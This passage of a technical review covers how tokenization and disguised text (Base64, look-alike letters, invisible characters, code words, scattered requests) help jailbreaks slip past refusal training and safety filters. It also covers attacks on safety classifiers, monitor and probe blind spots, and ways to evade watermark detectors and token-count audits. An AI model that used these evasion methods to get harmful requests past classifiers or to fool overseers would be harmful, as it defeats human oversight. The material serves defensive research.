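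StochasTok can't produce every split, because it repeatedly cuts tokens in two and both pieces must be in the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution". The split re·vol·ution is valid, but StochasTok can't reach it. It also produces some splits more often than others. Steger and colleagues wrote two versions that choose evenly among a wider range of splits. Training with these versions made little difference on random splits but more on splits chosen to cause errors, which lowered the conventionally trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. The model with the most varied training still got 69.6% right on those splits.

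They also derived a limit on how far a new split can change a model's output, for a simplified model with one layer:

γ = √2 ‖W‖ (d / (d − 1))² C₁C₂ √k

Here k measures how much the new split differs from the old one, W is the embedding table, d is the length of the model's internal vectors, and C₁C₂ reflects how much the attention layer can magnify a difference. A split with four times as many changes can have up to twice the effect. The formula holds for any training method, so it doesn't show by itself that training on varied splits helps. For that, the training would have to make W or C₁C₂ smaller. Steger and colleagues found that different splits of the same word had more similar internal representations after varied training, which suggests that it does, but the formula covers one attention layer and real models have many.

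The method requires more computation during training, but none when the model is run. Steger and colleagues used ten random splits of each of 10,000 examples, and each extra cut adds a token. Choosing evenly among splits also takes computation, since a ten-letter token can have up to 512 of them. Versions that required less computation worked less well. Using varied splits only in pretraining gave a small model mild protection. Putting ten examples with random splits in the prompt, without any training, reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's loss on the letter questions from 13.6 to 3.3 points, but helped less on most ordinary benchmarks.

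It isn't clear that the large improvement carries over to other tasks. Steger and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same kind of letter question, for which a finer split can reveal the answer. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with up to 30 copies of each in different splits, and tested it in all the languages in their study. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, and they consider the training an effective remedy. But accuracy on canonical tokens rose just as much, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and training on 30 identical copies of each question in canonical tokens produced most of both gains. The model lost 8.5% of its accuracy to random splits before the training and 8.6% after it.

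## Disguised and encoded text

The experiments in the previous section changed only the tokens. A disguise also changes the text, in a way that a person may not notice or that a capable model can undo. Someone might write a request in a code, swap some letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, or put invisible characters between letters. People have used all of these as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse.

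### Why refusal training missed encoded requests

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers first train a model on a huge variety of text, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests. The first stage gives the model many abilities that the second doesn't cover, such as reading Base64, a code that email and web pages use to carry files. Base64 writes every three bytes as four common characters, so "Hello, world" becomes a string of 16 letters and digits. Large models had probably seen enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it, but few if any of their refusal examples were encoded this way. As a result, a model can follow a harmful request in Base64 that it would refuse in plain text, a failure the paper calls mismatched generalization.

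They tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. Attacks based on this idea and a second one, about instructions that conflict with safety training, succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Both models are long out of date, but *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak techniques, still places encoding and obfuscation under the same explanation.

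Wei and colleagues also warned that the mismatch could worsen as models get larger, because larger models learn to read more codes. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters as well as to refusal training. A filter that can't read a code can't detect a harmful request written in it, whereas a model that decodes and answers the request had learned enough to refuse.

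### Disguises that change the tokens

Most people can't read Base64, and a program that searches it letter by letter for forbidden words would find none. Ciphers and agreed code words also hide meaning from any reader who doesn't know the code, so tokenization explains little of why they work.

Look-alike letters are different because people don't notice them. The Latin "a" is number 97 in Unicode and takes one byte. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same in most fonts, but it is number 1072 and takes two bytes, 208 and 176. If it replaces the Latin letter in a common English word, the usual merges no longer apply, and the tokenizer splits the word into smaller and rarer pieces. The different character code is enough to make a letter-by-letter search miss the word, but tokenization adds to the problem by changing how the whole word is represented.

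Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured how much of the damage from adding invisible characters comes from tokenization. They wanted to protect online exams by making questions that would look normal to a student but reach a chatbot corrupted. With one invisible character after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens. The table shows how Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode off, did on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

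| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 94.1% |
| Every character as its own token, nothing added | 91.4% |
| One invisible character after each character | 43.4% |
| Three invisible characters after each character | 2.6% |

Splitting the text lowered the score by less than 3 points, and adding the first set of invisible characters lowered it by another 48. The main difficulty for this model was therefore the invisible characters, not the broken-up words. Splitting alone had a much larger effect on the smallest model in the family, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its score fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

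Tokenization did matter in one variant, which added a visible "A" after each character. Adding one "A" cut accuracy to 3.2%, which was worse than adding two. Zhuo and colleagues found that the tokenizer was merging the added letter with its neighbors. When they forced every character into its own token, adding one "A" was no longer worse than adding two.

When three invisible characters were inserted after each character, DeepSeek's reasoning model still solved 70.6% of the problems, while Qwen3-30B solved almost none. If Qwen3-30B screened users' messages to DeepSeek's model, it could let through a disguised request that DeepSeek's model would still understand.

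### How well models restore altered letters

Hou and colleagues included a task of this kind, called OCR noise, in their SubTokenTest benchmark. The name refers to the errors that software makes when it converts scanned pages into text. The model receives a prompt in which letters have been replaced with similar-looking characters, is told that this may have happened, and is asked for the original. Some prompts are harmless and others are harmful requests or jailbreaks, but the model only has to restore the text.

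There are two scores. Exact match requires every character to be right. Similarity gives partial credit:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text),

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns the answer into the original. Restoring "lowest" as "lowost" scores 0 on exact match but 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, on similarity.

| Model | Exact match | Similarity | Average tokens written |
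|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.99 | 7,694 |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 0.95 | 328 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 47% | 0.97 | 3,325 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 20% | 0.94 | 619 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12% | 0.94 | 12,672 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.57 | 12,614 |

The exact-match scores understate how well o4-mini did. At the low setting it got four prompts in five wrong, but its answers were 94% similar to the originals on average, so most of the errors must have been small slips in readable text. Qwen 2.5 7B lost far more of the text. Its score may be low partly because it failed to finish some answers, since it wrote more than 12,000 tokens per prompt and an answer without the required tags counts as zero.

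Several widely used open safety filters have 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of the model that scored 0%. Such filters may be unable to read disguised text that a larger model reads easily, though the task didn't test any filters. A filter doesn't need to restore every letter to recognize a dangerous topic, and it could treat garbled text as suspicious in itself. Its developers can also train it on disguised examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that smaller filters miss more. The team trained safety classifiers of five sizes at Anthropic and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks, though these were of many kinds.

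### What Unicode normalization leaves alone

A defender can undo some disguises before a filter receives the text, starting with normalization. Unicode defines several standard forms of it. NFC, the mildest common one, only makes the encoding consistent when the same character can be written in two ways, such as "Å" as one character or as "A" followed by a combining ring. NFKC also replaces characters that Unicode classes as variants of a plainer one.

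| In the text | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| Full-width "ａ", used in East Asian typesetting | a |
| Gothic-style "𝔗", used in mathematics | T |
| 2⁵ | 25 |
| Cyrillic "а" | unchanged |
| Zero-width space (invisible) | unchanged |

Normalization leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode classifies it as a letter of another alphabet that looks like a Latin one. No standard normalization form merges such pairs (*Stringalign*, 2026). In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a program that detects AI-written English. When they replaced a fifth of the letters with look-alikes, 41% of the machine-written texts escaped detection. NFKC did not change that figure, but a short table that maps common look-alikes to Latin letters cut it to 2%.

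Unicode publishes much longer tables of this kind with its security standard, Technical Standard 39. The standard uses them to compare strings. A program replaces each character with a representative of its look-alike group, and two strings are confusable if the results match. This can reveal that one web address imitates another, but the replaced text isn't necessarily good to read.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared the full list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters, with their own table of 47 pairs, using nine detectors of AI-written English. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table 61.8%, but detection recovered about equally well with either. The full list also rewrote 15% of documents that nobody had tampered with, compared with 3% for the short table. It made four of the nine detectors flag more human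 writing, while the short table did this to none. One reason is that the full list maps several characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital "I" can become a lowercase "l".

Invisible characters were easier to deal with. Adding them to human-written documents raised the share that one detector falsely flagged as AI-written from 1% to 98%, so a disguise can cause false alarms as well as misses. Deleting the characters brought the rate back to 1%. Such detectors judge whether AI wrote a text, not whether it is harmful, so these rates don't transfer to safety filters, though the same deletion would repair the text.

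The stage at which a developer cleans the text also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI writing, found that cleaning the training data removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it receives in use.

### The cost to ordinary multilingual text

Both look-alike experiments used English, in which a Cyrillic letter is nearly always out of place. In Russian text, a look-alike table would turn the word "сор", meaning litter, into "cop", because all its letters have Latin doubles. Most Russian words would change only in part, producing the mixture of alphabets that the table was meant to remove.

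Replacing letters only in words that already mix alphabets would spare Russian, but not every language. Uzbek writers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) points out that strings mixing the two are ordinary in Uzbek text, although Standard 39 treats them as a sign of risk.

Other cleaning steps do similar damage. *DeBERTa-ConPara*'s procedure strips accents, which would make the French words for "fisherman" (pêcheur) and "sinner" (pécheur) identical. It also deletes every invisible formatting character, including one that standard Persian spelling needs to keep certain letters from joining. NFKC turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections for linguists, notes that NFKC is considered "destructive" for this kind of reason, but adopts it anyway and suggests recording the lost information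 separately.

A safety filter can avoid much of this harm by working on a copy, so that the model still receives what the user wrote. The filter can also check the original. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule-based filter that checks 93 patterns against four versions of each input: the original, a normalized one, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lowercase. If normalization garbles a Russian sentence, the filter still has it intact in the original. However, each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm.

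### Decoding before checking

A character table can't undo Base64, so a filter has to decode it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) does this before classifying a prompt, because its classifier otherwise has trouble telling encoded requests from harmless ones. The encoded part is hard to find because Base64 uses all the ordinary letters. Reflex-Guard looks for runs of four characters from the Base64 alphabet, so the word "west" would match. According to the paper, such patterns aren't enough by themselves.

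A filter also cannot block all encoded text, because some of it is harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each disguise in its list of risks with an innocent use of the same form, such as decoding a greeting, asking why web addresses contain percent signs, or practicing Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, asked the protected model itself to do the decoding. It transcribes any text in an image and restates the request in plain language without answering it, and a separate filter then checks the restatement. They tried eleven disguises on each of 100 harmful requests. Five of the disguises were text, including Base64, formal logic and program code, and six were images. Because an attacker can pick whichever disguise works, they counted a request as broken if any of the eleven succeeded:

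success rate = (1/|B|) Σ maxₐ s(a, b), for all b in B,

where B is the set of requests and s(a, b) is 1 if disguise a works on request b and 0 otherwise. The choice of measure has a large effect. Against the best single filter for each of two models, the average disguise succeeded 17% to 20% of the time, but at least one disguise worked on 66% to 82% of the requests.

The table gives the results for two filters protecting Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images. The harmless requests come from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer such refusals.

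| What the filter checks | WildGuard: requests broken | WildGuard: harmless requests refused | Llama Guard 3: requests broken | Llama Guard 3: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89% | 25.8% | 89% | 25.8% |
| The text as sent | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| The decoded text | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| The text before and after decoding | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

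Decoding alone made Llama Guard 3 worse because of requests written as program code. The filter blocked 94% of harmful requests in that form but only 21% of the same requests after decoding, since the plain restatement lost whatever had triggered the filter. Checking the text both before and after decoding helped every filter in the study but also raised refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of filter, model and procedure in the main experiment kept broken requests to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless ones. The study covers only small open models and filters that check requests, so stronger systems may do better.

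Filters that accept only text blocked 0% of the requests hidden in images because they received only a harmless placeholder, so tokenization doesn't explain that result. Once the model had transcribed the images, the filters blocked 67% to 90% of the requests. When requests were written as code, the filters received every character, so missing input can't explain the results. On average, the filters blocked 97.4% of plain harmful requests and 43.4% of the same requests in code. Unfamiliar tokens could explain part of that gap, but a filter trained mainly on ordinary sentences would probably struggle with code however the tokenizer split it.

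### Checking the answer as well as the request

Even when a disguised request gets past an input filter, a filter on the output can stop the answer if it is in plain language. Sharma and colleagues therefore put one classifier on the input and another on the output. After each new token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can cut the answer off partway.

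They trained the input and output classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. To deal with the mismatch Wei and colleagues had described, they also varied the examples with translations, paraphrases, known jailbreak techniques and other changes. The input classifier learned to block attempts to set up a private code with the model, since the output classifier might not be able to decode the reply.

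The main test used jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons questions against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks included ciphers and translations, and 5,681 of them used techniques that were absent from the rewriting step in training. The model blocked 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, no paid tester found a method that worked on all ten target questions. But that prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

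Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking fragments through a long prompt, or have the model answer in code words that only the prompt explained. Neither trick depends on tokens, and the code words would also mislead a person who saw only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt.

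| System | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Adjusted for the number of queries, the change from 13 to 2 is a drop of about half. The difference between 2 and 1 is too small to mean much. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but they measured the older design at 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the final system. The last stage mainly reduced compute, to about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier used. These rates, like the 95%, cover jailbreaks in general and don't show how well the classifiers handle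 disguised text.

Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker, because it has to put effort into the code. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49.0% with the other. The difference worries them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

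The final system first checks exchanges with a probe on the guarded model's own hidden states, and sends only suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The probe doesn't need its own decoder because, if the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its hidden states should contain some trace of that meaning. A separate classifier has to work out the meaning again from the text, possibly with a different tokenizer.

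## Classifiers and auditors that do not read the model's own tokens

Safety classifiers, probes and people who read logs can all oversee a language model, but they receive different inputs. A separate classifier takes the text and splits it with its own tokenizer. A probe takes the model's hidden states, which the model computed from its own tokens. Someone reading a log usually gets only the text. If a model with the toy vocabulary from the first section received "lowest" as low·es·t (13, 10, 7) instead of the usual low·est (13, 11), the log would usually show "lowest" either way.

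| Overseer | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Classifier with another tokenizer | "lowest", split in its own way, perhaps as lo·west |
| Probe on the model | hidden states for low, es and t |
| Reader of a text log | "lowest" |

Only the probe receives anything that depends on the unusual split.

### A classifier with its own vocabulary

A classifier can miss a harmful input because its tokenizer breaks the text into unfamiliar pieces while the model's tokenizer doesn't. The classifier may also have its own glitch tokens, and a small classifier may fail to read disguised text that a larger model understands. But a mismatch between the tokenizers can also protect against attacks, because an attack tuned to one vocabulary may not work on another.

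*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes an attack on a safety classifier built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model. The attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful prompt and keeps replacing them one at a time until the classifier rates the prompt as safe. Leong then gave 50 prompts that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier to Llama Guard 3, a larger classifier with a different tokenizer. None of them fooled it, although some lowered its harmfulness score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81.

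The tokenizers may be part of the reason. Leong split the text of 100 random DeBERTa token sequences with Llama Guard's tokenizer, and the number of tokens rose by a factor of 1.73 on average, so 20 tokens became about 35. Swapping one DeBERTa token can move several token boundaries for Llama Guard, and a string tuned token by token may then lose its effect.

Leong offers this as an untested hypothesis, and it may not explain much. Random tokens rarely form words, so the ratio for ordinary prose is probably much closer to 1. A third classifier, Text-Moderation, also resisted the attacks, and its scores differed from DeBERTa's even more than Llama Guard's did (by an average of 0.90 versus 0.78 on a 0-to-1 scale). Text-Moderation belongs to DeBERTa's family and presumably shares its vocabulary, so different training alone may stop these attacks from transferring. Training the same classifier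 twice with different tokenizers would be a cleaner test.

Tokenizers also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If a classifier accepts 500 tokens and splits text into 1.7 times as many tokens as the model does, it covers only about the first 290 of the model's tokens. In one of Leong's experiments, the program cut every text at 1,000 characters. This removed the attack string from 4 of 22 examples, and DeBERTa then rated those four as harmful. The cutoff helped in this case, but the classifier would miss a harmful request placed after it.

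Monitors that reason before they answer also need a token limit high enough to cover both the reasoning and the answer. With a limit of 16 output tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. The program that collected the scores recorded a default score for each empty answer, which hid the failures. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed about 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with attack strings.

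### A probe on the model's activations

A simple probe turns a hidden state h into a score

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the developers fit the weights w and the number b to labeled examples. The probe never splits any text, so it can't split it differently from the model. If the model receives low·es·t, its hidden states come from those three tokens. After the early layers, where models tend to put split words back together, the probe may receive almost the same numbers as usual. It does share the model's blind spots. If the model can't make sense of a disguised request, its hidden states won't contain the meaning either, although a model that doesn't understand a request is also unlikely to fulfill it.

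However, w fits only one model. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, and a model represented "this is about weapons" as (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) would give w · h = 2. A second model could represent the same thing as (0, 2) and work equally well, but the old probe would give 0. Nothing in training makes two models use the same directions, so developers have to fit a new probe for each model.

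A new tokenizer usually has the same effect, because developers then have to retrain the model. It also changes how many hidden states a text has and where they are, which matters if the probe reads only the last token of a message. After a repair such as GlitchPatch, the old probe would still run, but its developers would need to test it again because it would receive hidden states for token sequences that may be missing from its training examples.

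Detectors for watermarks, hidden statistical signals that mark text as AI-generated, can fail badly when someone moves them to another model. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested four watermarks whose detectors use an embedding model to convert each sentence into a vector. The detectors found 91.8% to 99.8% of marked texts with the original embedding model, but only 3.7% to 9.2% on average with other embedding models. They couldn't run at all when the new vectors had a different length.

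These detectors depend on one model's vectors, just as safety probes do. When a detector can't run, the failure is obvious. But an updated model often has hidden states of the same length as its predecessor's, so an old probe would keep producing scores. Leong cites a 2026 study of safety classifiers that take embeddings as input, in which a small drift in the embeddings ruined accuracy while the classifiers remained confident.

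### What a text log leaves out

A log that contains "lowest" doesn't show which of the word's nine token sequences the model used, because encoding the word again always gives the tokens 13, 11.

Such differences are fairly common in ordinary model output. For *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three models, then decoded and re-encoded them. In one example, a model wrote "nobody" as "no" plus "body", but the tokenizer encoded it as a single token. The table shows the share of texts in which at least one token changed.

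| Tokens generated | Llama 2 7B, English | Swallow 7B, Japanese | Qwen 2.5 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 33.6% | 15.5% | 39.4% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

In most cases, less than 0.5% of the individual tokens differed. Some of Llama's differences came from the special start-of-text and end-of-text markers that it sometimes produced as output. These differences matter to someone who needs the exact tokens or their count, but not to someone reading a log for its meaning.

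### Paying by the token

Customers who pay for a model by the token see the tokens the provider reports, not the ones the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, Dam·ascus, but the provider reports the same word as Da·ma·s·cus and charges for four. Encoding the answer with a public tokenizer would show that it normally takes two tokens, but this wouldn't prove that the provider had lied, because models sometimes produce unusual splits. The provider could also publish a different tokenizer from the one the model uses.

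The incentive follows from the provider's profit on an answer:

profit = r₀ · (tokens reported) − c₀ · (tokens generated) − k,

where r₀ is the price of a token, c₀ is the cost of generating one, and k is the cost of working out a false report. The generation cost depends on what the model did, so every extra token in the report adds r₀ to the profit. The text's value to the customer stays the same. Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could halve its price and report twice as many tokens, which would bring in as much per answer as an honest competitor earns while looking cheaper.

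One remedy is to make providers publish the model's probabilities for each token. Many systems use top-p sampling, which chooses the next token only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a reported token lies outside that set, the model can't have produced it. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest token sequence that passes this check is NP-hard, so a provider can't expect to find the most profitable false report efficiently.

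The provider can still find a profitable tokenization. In the paper's simple method, it splits a few tokens, runs the model once to check that the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't. With Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the bill by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, but by only 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. These figures are for a temperature of 1.3, which makes the model's choices more random and unusual splits more plausible. They also come from a simulation, so they aren't evidence that any company overcharges customers this way.

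Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore argue for charging by the character. Assume that the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices. If two token sequences spell the same text but have different prices, the provider gains by reporting the more expensive one, so a price that removes the incentive has to be the same for both. Single characters are also in the vocabulary, so one valid sequence for any text is the text split into characters. Every other sequence must have the same price as that one:

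r(t) = Σ n(a) · r(a), for all characters a,

where n(a) is the number of times the character a occurs in the text and r(a) is its price. If all characters have the same price, "Damascus" costs eight characters no matter how the provider says the model split it, and the customer can count them.

To keep its average profit margin, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters. Profit would vary more from answer to answer. In the tests with Llama 3.2 1B, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, and the unprofitable ones were typically in languages other than English, which need more tokens per character. The formula would allow a higher price for characters in those languages' scripts. Charging by the character wouldn't stop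 a provider from making its model more long-winded, and customers can't count the characters of reasoning they never see.

### Auditing the reported tokens

An outside auditor can look for overcharging without any change in how providers charge. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, assume that the auditor has access to the model's next-token probabilities, either because the model is open or because a regulator requires it. For each answer, the auditor calculates

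E = (tokens reported) − (tokens expected).

The expected number is the average length of the token sequences that the model would use for that exact text. To estimate it, the auditor has the model write the text several times, ruling out any token that would lead to different text, and then reweights the results to correct for this restriction. The auditor also keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

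new M = M · (1 + λE).

The constant λ controls how much each answer affects M. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and M has no tendency to grow. The auditor flags the provider if M passes 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening to an honest provider. For Llama 3.2 1B, λ was 0.07. A provider that added exactly three tokens to each answer would multiply M by 1.21 every time and pass 20 after 16 answers. Real counts vary, so detection takes longer. In simulations with three models, the audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers and flagged no honest provider in 150 runs per model. The auditor can also use token sequences that customers saved earlier, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

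In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way around the test. Their simulated provider added 10,000 tokens to every tenth answer and reported 41 too few for each of the others. Over 1,000 answers, it overcharged by 50.85% without being detected. This works because M is a product of the evidence from each answer, not a sum. If λ is 0.01, each answer that is 41 tokens short multiplies M by 0.59, so nine of them shrink it to less than a hundredth of its value. The inflated answer then multiplies it by 101, which leaves M lower than it was ten answers earlier, even though the customer has paid for 9,631 extra tokens.

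This doesn't contradict the guarantee in the earlier paper, which for a constant λ requires that E not vary too much. It also doesn't show that the audit fails when the auditor checks the tokens themselves. The figures imply that an honest answer averaged about 1,900 tokens. An English text of that length has fewer than 10,000 characters, so even splitting it into single characters couldn't add 10,000 tokens. The normal split is also usually close to the shortest one, so the provider would have trouble finding sequences 41 tokens shorter for the other answers. An auditor who demands the token sequence and decodes it would probably catch this version of the attack, but one who accepts only a token count might not.

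Hoque and colleagues also report that the auditor's estimates were too high for honest answers, so the provider could overcharge without any trick. The earlier paper proved that the estimates are right on average, but only for text that the audited model generated. Hoque and colleagues used texts from public datasets, which may explain the difference.

Hidden reasoning is much harder to audit. CoIn has the provider submit the hidden reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens and checks whether the blocks are relevant to the answer. Repeated blocks are just as relevant as the originals, so Hoque and colleagues could inflate the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection, turning a $100 bill into about $1,569. PALACE predicts the amount of reasoning from the question and the answer. Rewriting the answers to be longer, without any extra reasoning, raised its estimates by 30%.

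### Watermarks and the wrong tokenizer

Watermark detectors also need tokens but receive text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, it uses a secret key and the preceding few words to choose between them, instead of choosing at random. Someone with the key can later check whether a text's words fit those choices. Anthropic plans to offer this check as a service.

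A simpler kind of watermark shows why the detector needs the right tokenizer. The key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favors one of them. The detector splits the text into tokens, works out the halves again, and counts how many tokens fall in the favored ones. Unmarked text should score about 50%, and marked text should score higher. The halves are sets of token numbers, which differ between tokenizers. In Qwen 2.5's vocabulary, " watermark" is the single token 88006, while the open model Pythia uses two tokens, 37385 and 782. A detector with the wrong tokenizer looks up the wrong numbers and finds about 50% whether or not the text is marked.

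Wang and Li tested detectors for five token-based watermarks. The detectors found 96.5% to 100% of marked texts with the right tokenizer, but only 0.6% to 5.9% with other tokenizers, depending on the method and the type of text. For SynthID, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0.6%. The detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, so most of the results with other tokenizers are no better than chance.

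A company that checks for its own watermark knows which tokenizer to use. The problem arises for a teacher or reviewer who doesn't know which model, if any, wrote a text. Trying six tokenizers would in theory raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to

1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.85%,

and Wang and Li measured 5.4% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold for each test corrects this but may miss more marked texts, and the search fails if the right tokenizer isn't among the six. Companies also use different keys. Anthropic notes that its key can't identify text from another company's AI.

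ByteMark, Wang and Li's own method, uses the bytes of the text, which are the same for every model. A shared key assigns a random-looking score between 0 and 1 to each byte, depending on the few bytes before it. Each model favors tokens whose bytes have a high average score. If ū is the average over m distinct combinations of a byte and its context, the detector calculates

z = √(12m) · (ū − ½).

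For 600 combinations with an average of 0.55, z is about 4.2, far above the threshold of about 2.3 that would flag 1% of unmarked texts. ByteMark detected 99.5% of marked texts on average and slowed generation by less than 3%. But it works only if companies agree on a method and share a key, and anyone who obtained the key would compromise the watermark for all of them.

Even with the right tokenizer, a detector can recover different tokens from the ones the model produced, as with "nobody". Yan and Murawaki reduce these mismatches during generation. If decoding and re-encoding the text would change the latest token, the program first generates a few more tokens, because many mismatches disappear as the text continues. If the mismatch remains, it goes back and chooses a different token. This generally made watermarks easier to detect.

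A mismatch does more damage when a watermark carries a message. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, store an identifier, such as a user's number, as a code with one bit per token. If encoding the text again merges two tokens into one, every later bit moves forward by one place. Suppose the code begins 10110010 and the detector loses the second bit. If the next bit is 1, the detector reads 11100101, and five of the eight positions are wrong. For codes of 127 bits, comparing position by position is guaranteed to correct up to 17 errors, and a shift near the start would usually cause far more. Janas and colleagues recommend comparing codes by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions between them, which is two in this example. They also check during generation that the tokens stay the same when the text is decoded and encoded again.

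### What an overseer could record or require

Many of these problems would disappear if logs kept the token IDs with the text. An ID from a vocabulary of 200,000 entries needs 18 bits, less than an average English word takes as text. An overseer could decode the IDs to check that they match the logged text, then encode the text again to look for unusual splits. Finding one in a user's message would be a warning sign, because typing alone can't produce it. Such splits are common in the model's own answers and don't indicate tampering there.

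The numbers can't be interpreted without the exact tokenizer, so a log should also identify the tokenizer's version, any normalization, and any later substitutions like GlitchPatch's. Alqahtani and colleagues say that developers document tokenizers poorly. They recommend recording the rules for splitting text so that others can reproduce them, and checking vocabularies for anomalies and unexpected changes.

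A provider that writes the log can also falsify it. Hoque and colleagues suggest counting tokens inside trusted hardware that the provider can't tamper with. The hardware would return a signed receipt for each request, which would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, a provider could still feed padded text into the counter, so the hardware would also have to certify the model's computation. They discuss this as a possibility but haven't built it. Customers would also have to trust the hardware's maker.

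An overseer can also use more than one classifier and look for disagreement. Leong tried this on 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa rated as safe. Llama Guard's score differed suspiciously from DeBERTa's on 37, Text-Moderation's did on 46, and at least one of the two did on 48. Adding a third classifier caught nothing more. Each additional classifier also brings its own false alarms, so the thresholds have to become stricter, which Leong didn't do.

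An attacker who knows the second classifier can try to fool both at once. In a small test with full access to two classifiers, this worked on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first rated as harmful. Both classifiers were versions of the same DeBERTa model. A pair with different tokenizers might be harder to fool together, since each swapped token would have to help under both vocabularies, but Leong didn't test a joint attack on such a pair.

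## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

Many of the problems described so far start with a fixed vocabulary, so an obvious remedy is to remove it. A byte model reads a text's UTF-8 bytes directly. The word "lowest" becomes 108, 111, 119, 101, 115, 116, so the network receives each letter separately. People often call such models tokenizer-free, but *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that UTF-8 is then the tokenizer and the 256 possible bytes are its vocabulary.

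The drawback of reading bytes is that sequences are longer. English text has four to five bytes per token, so a model that processes every byte the way an ordinary model processes a token does more than four times as much computation. Most byte models therefore group the bytes inside the network.

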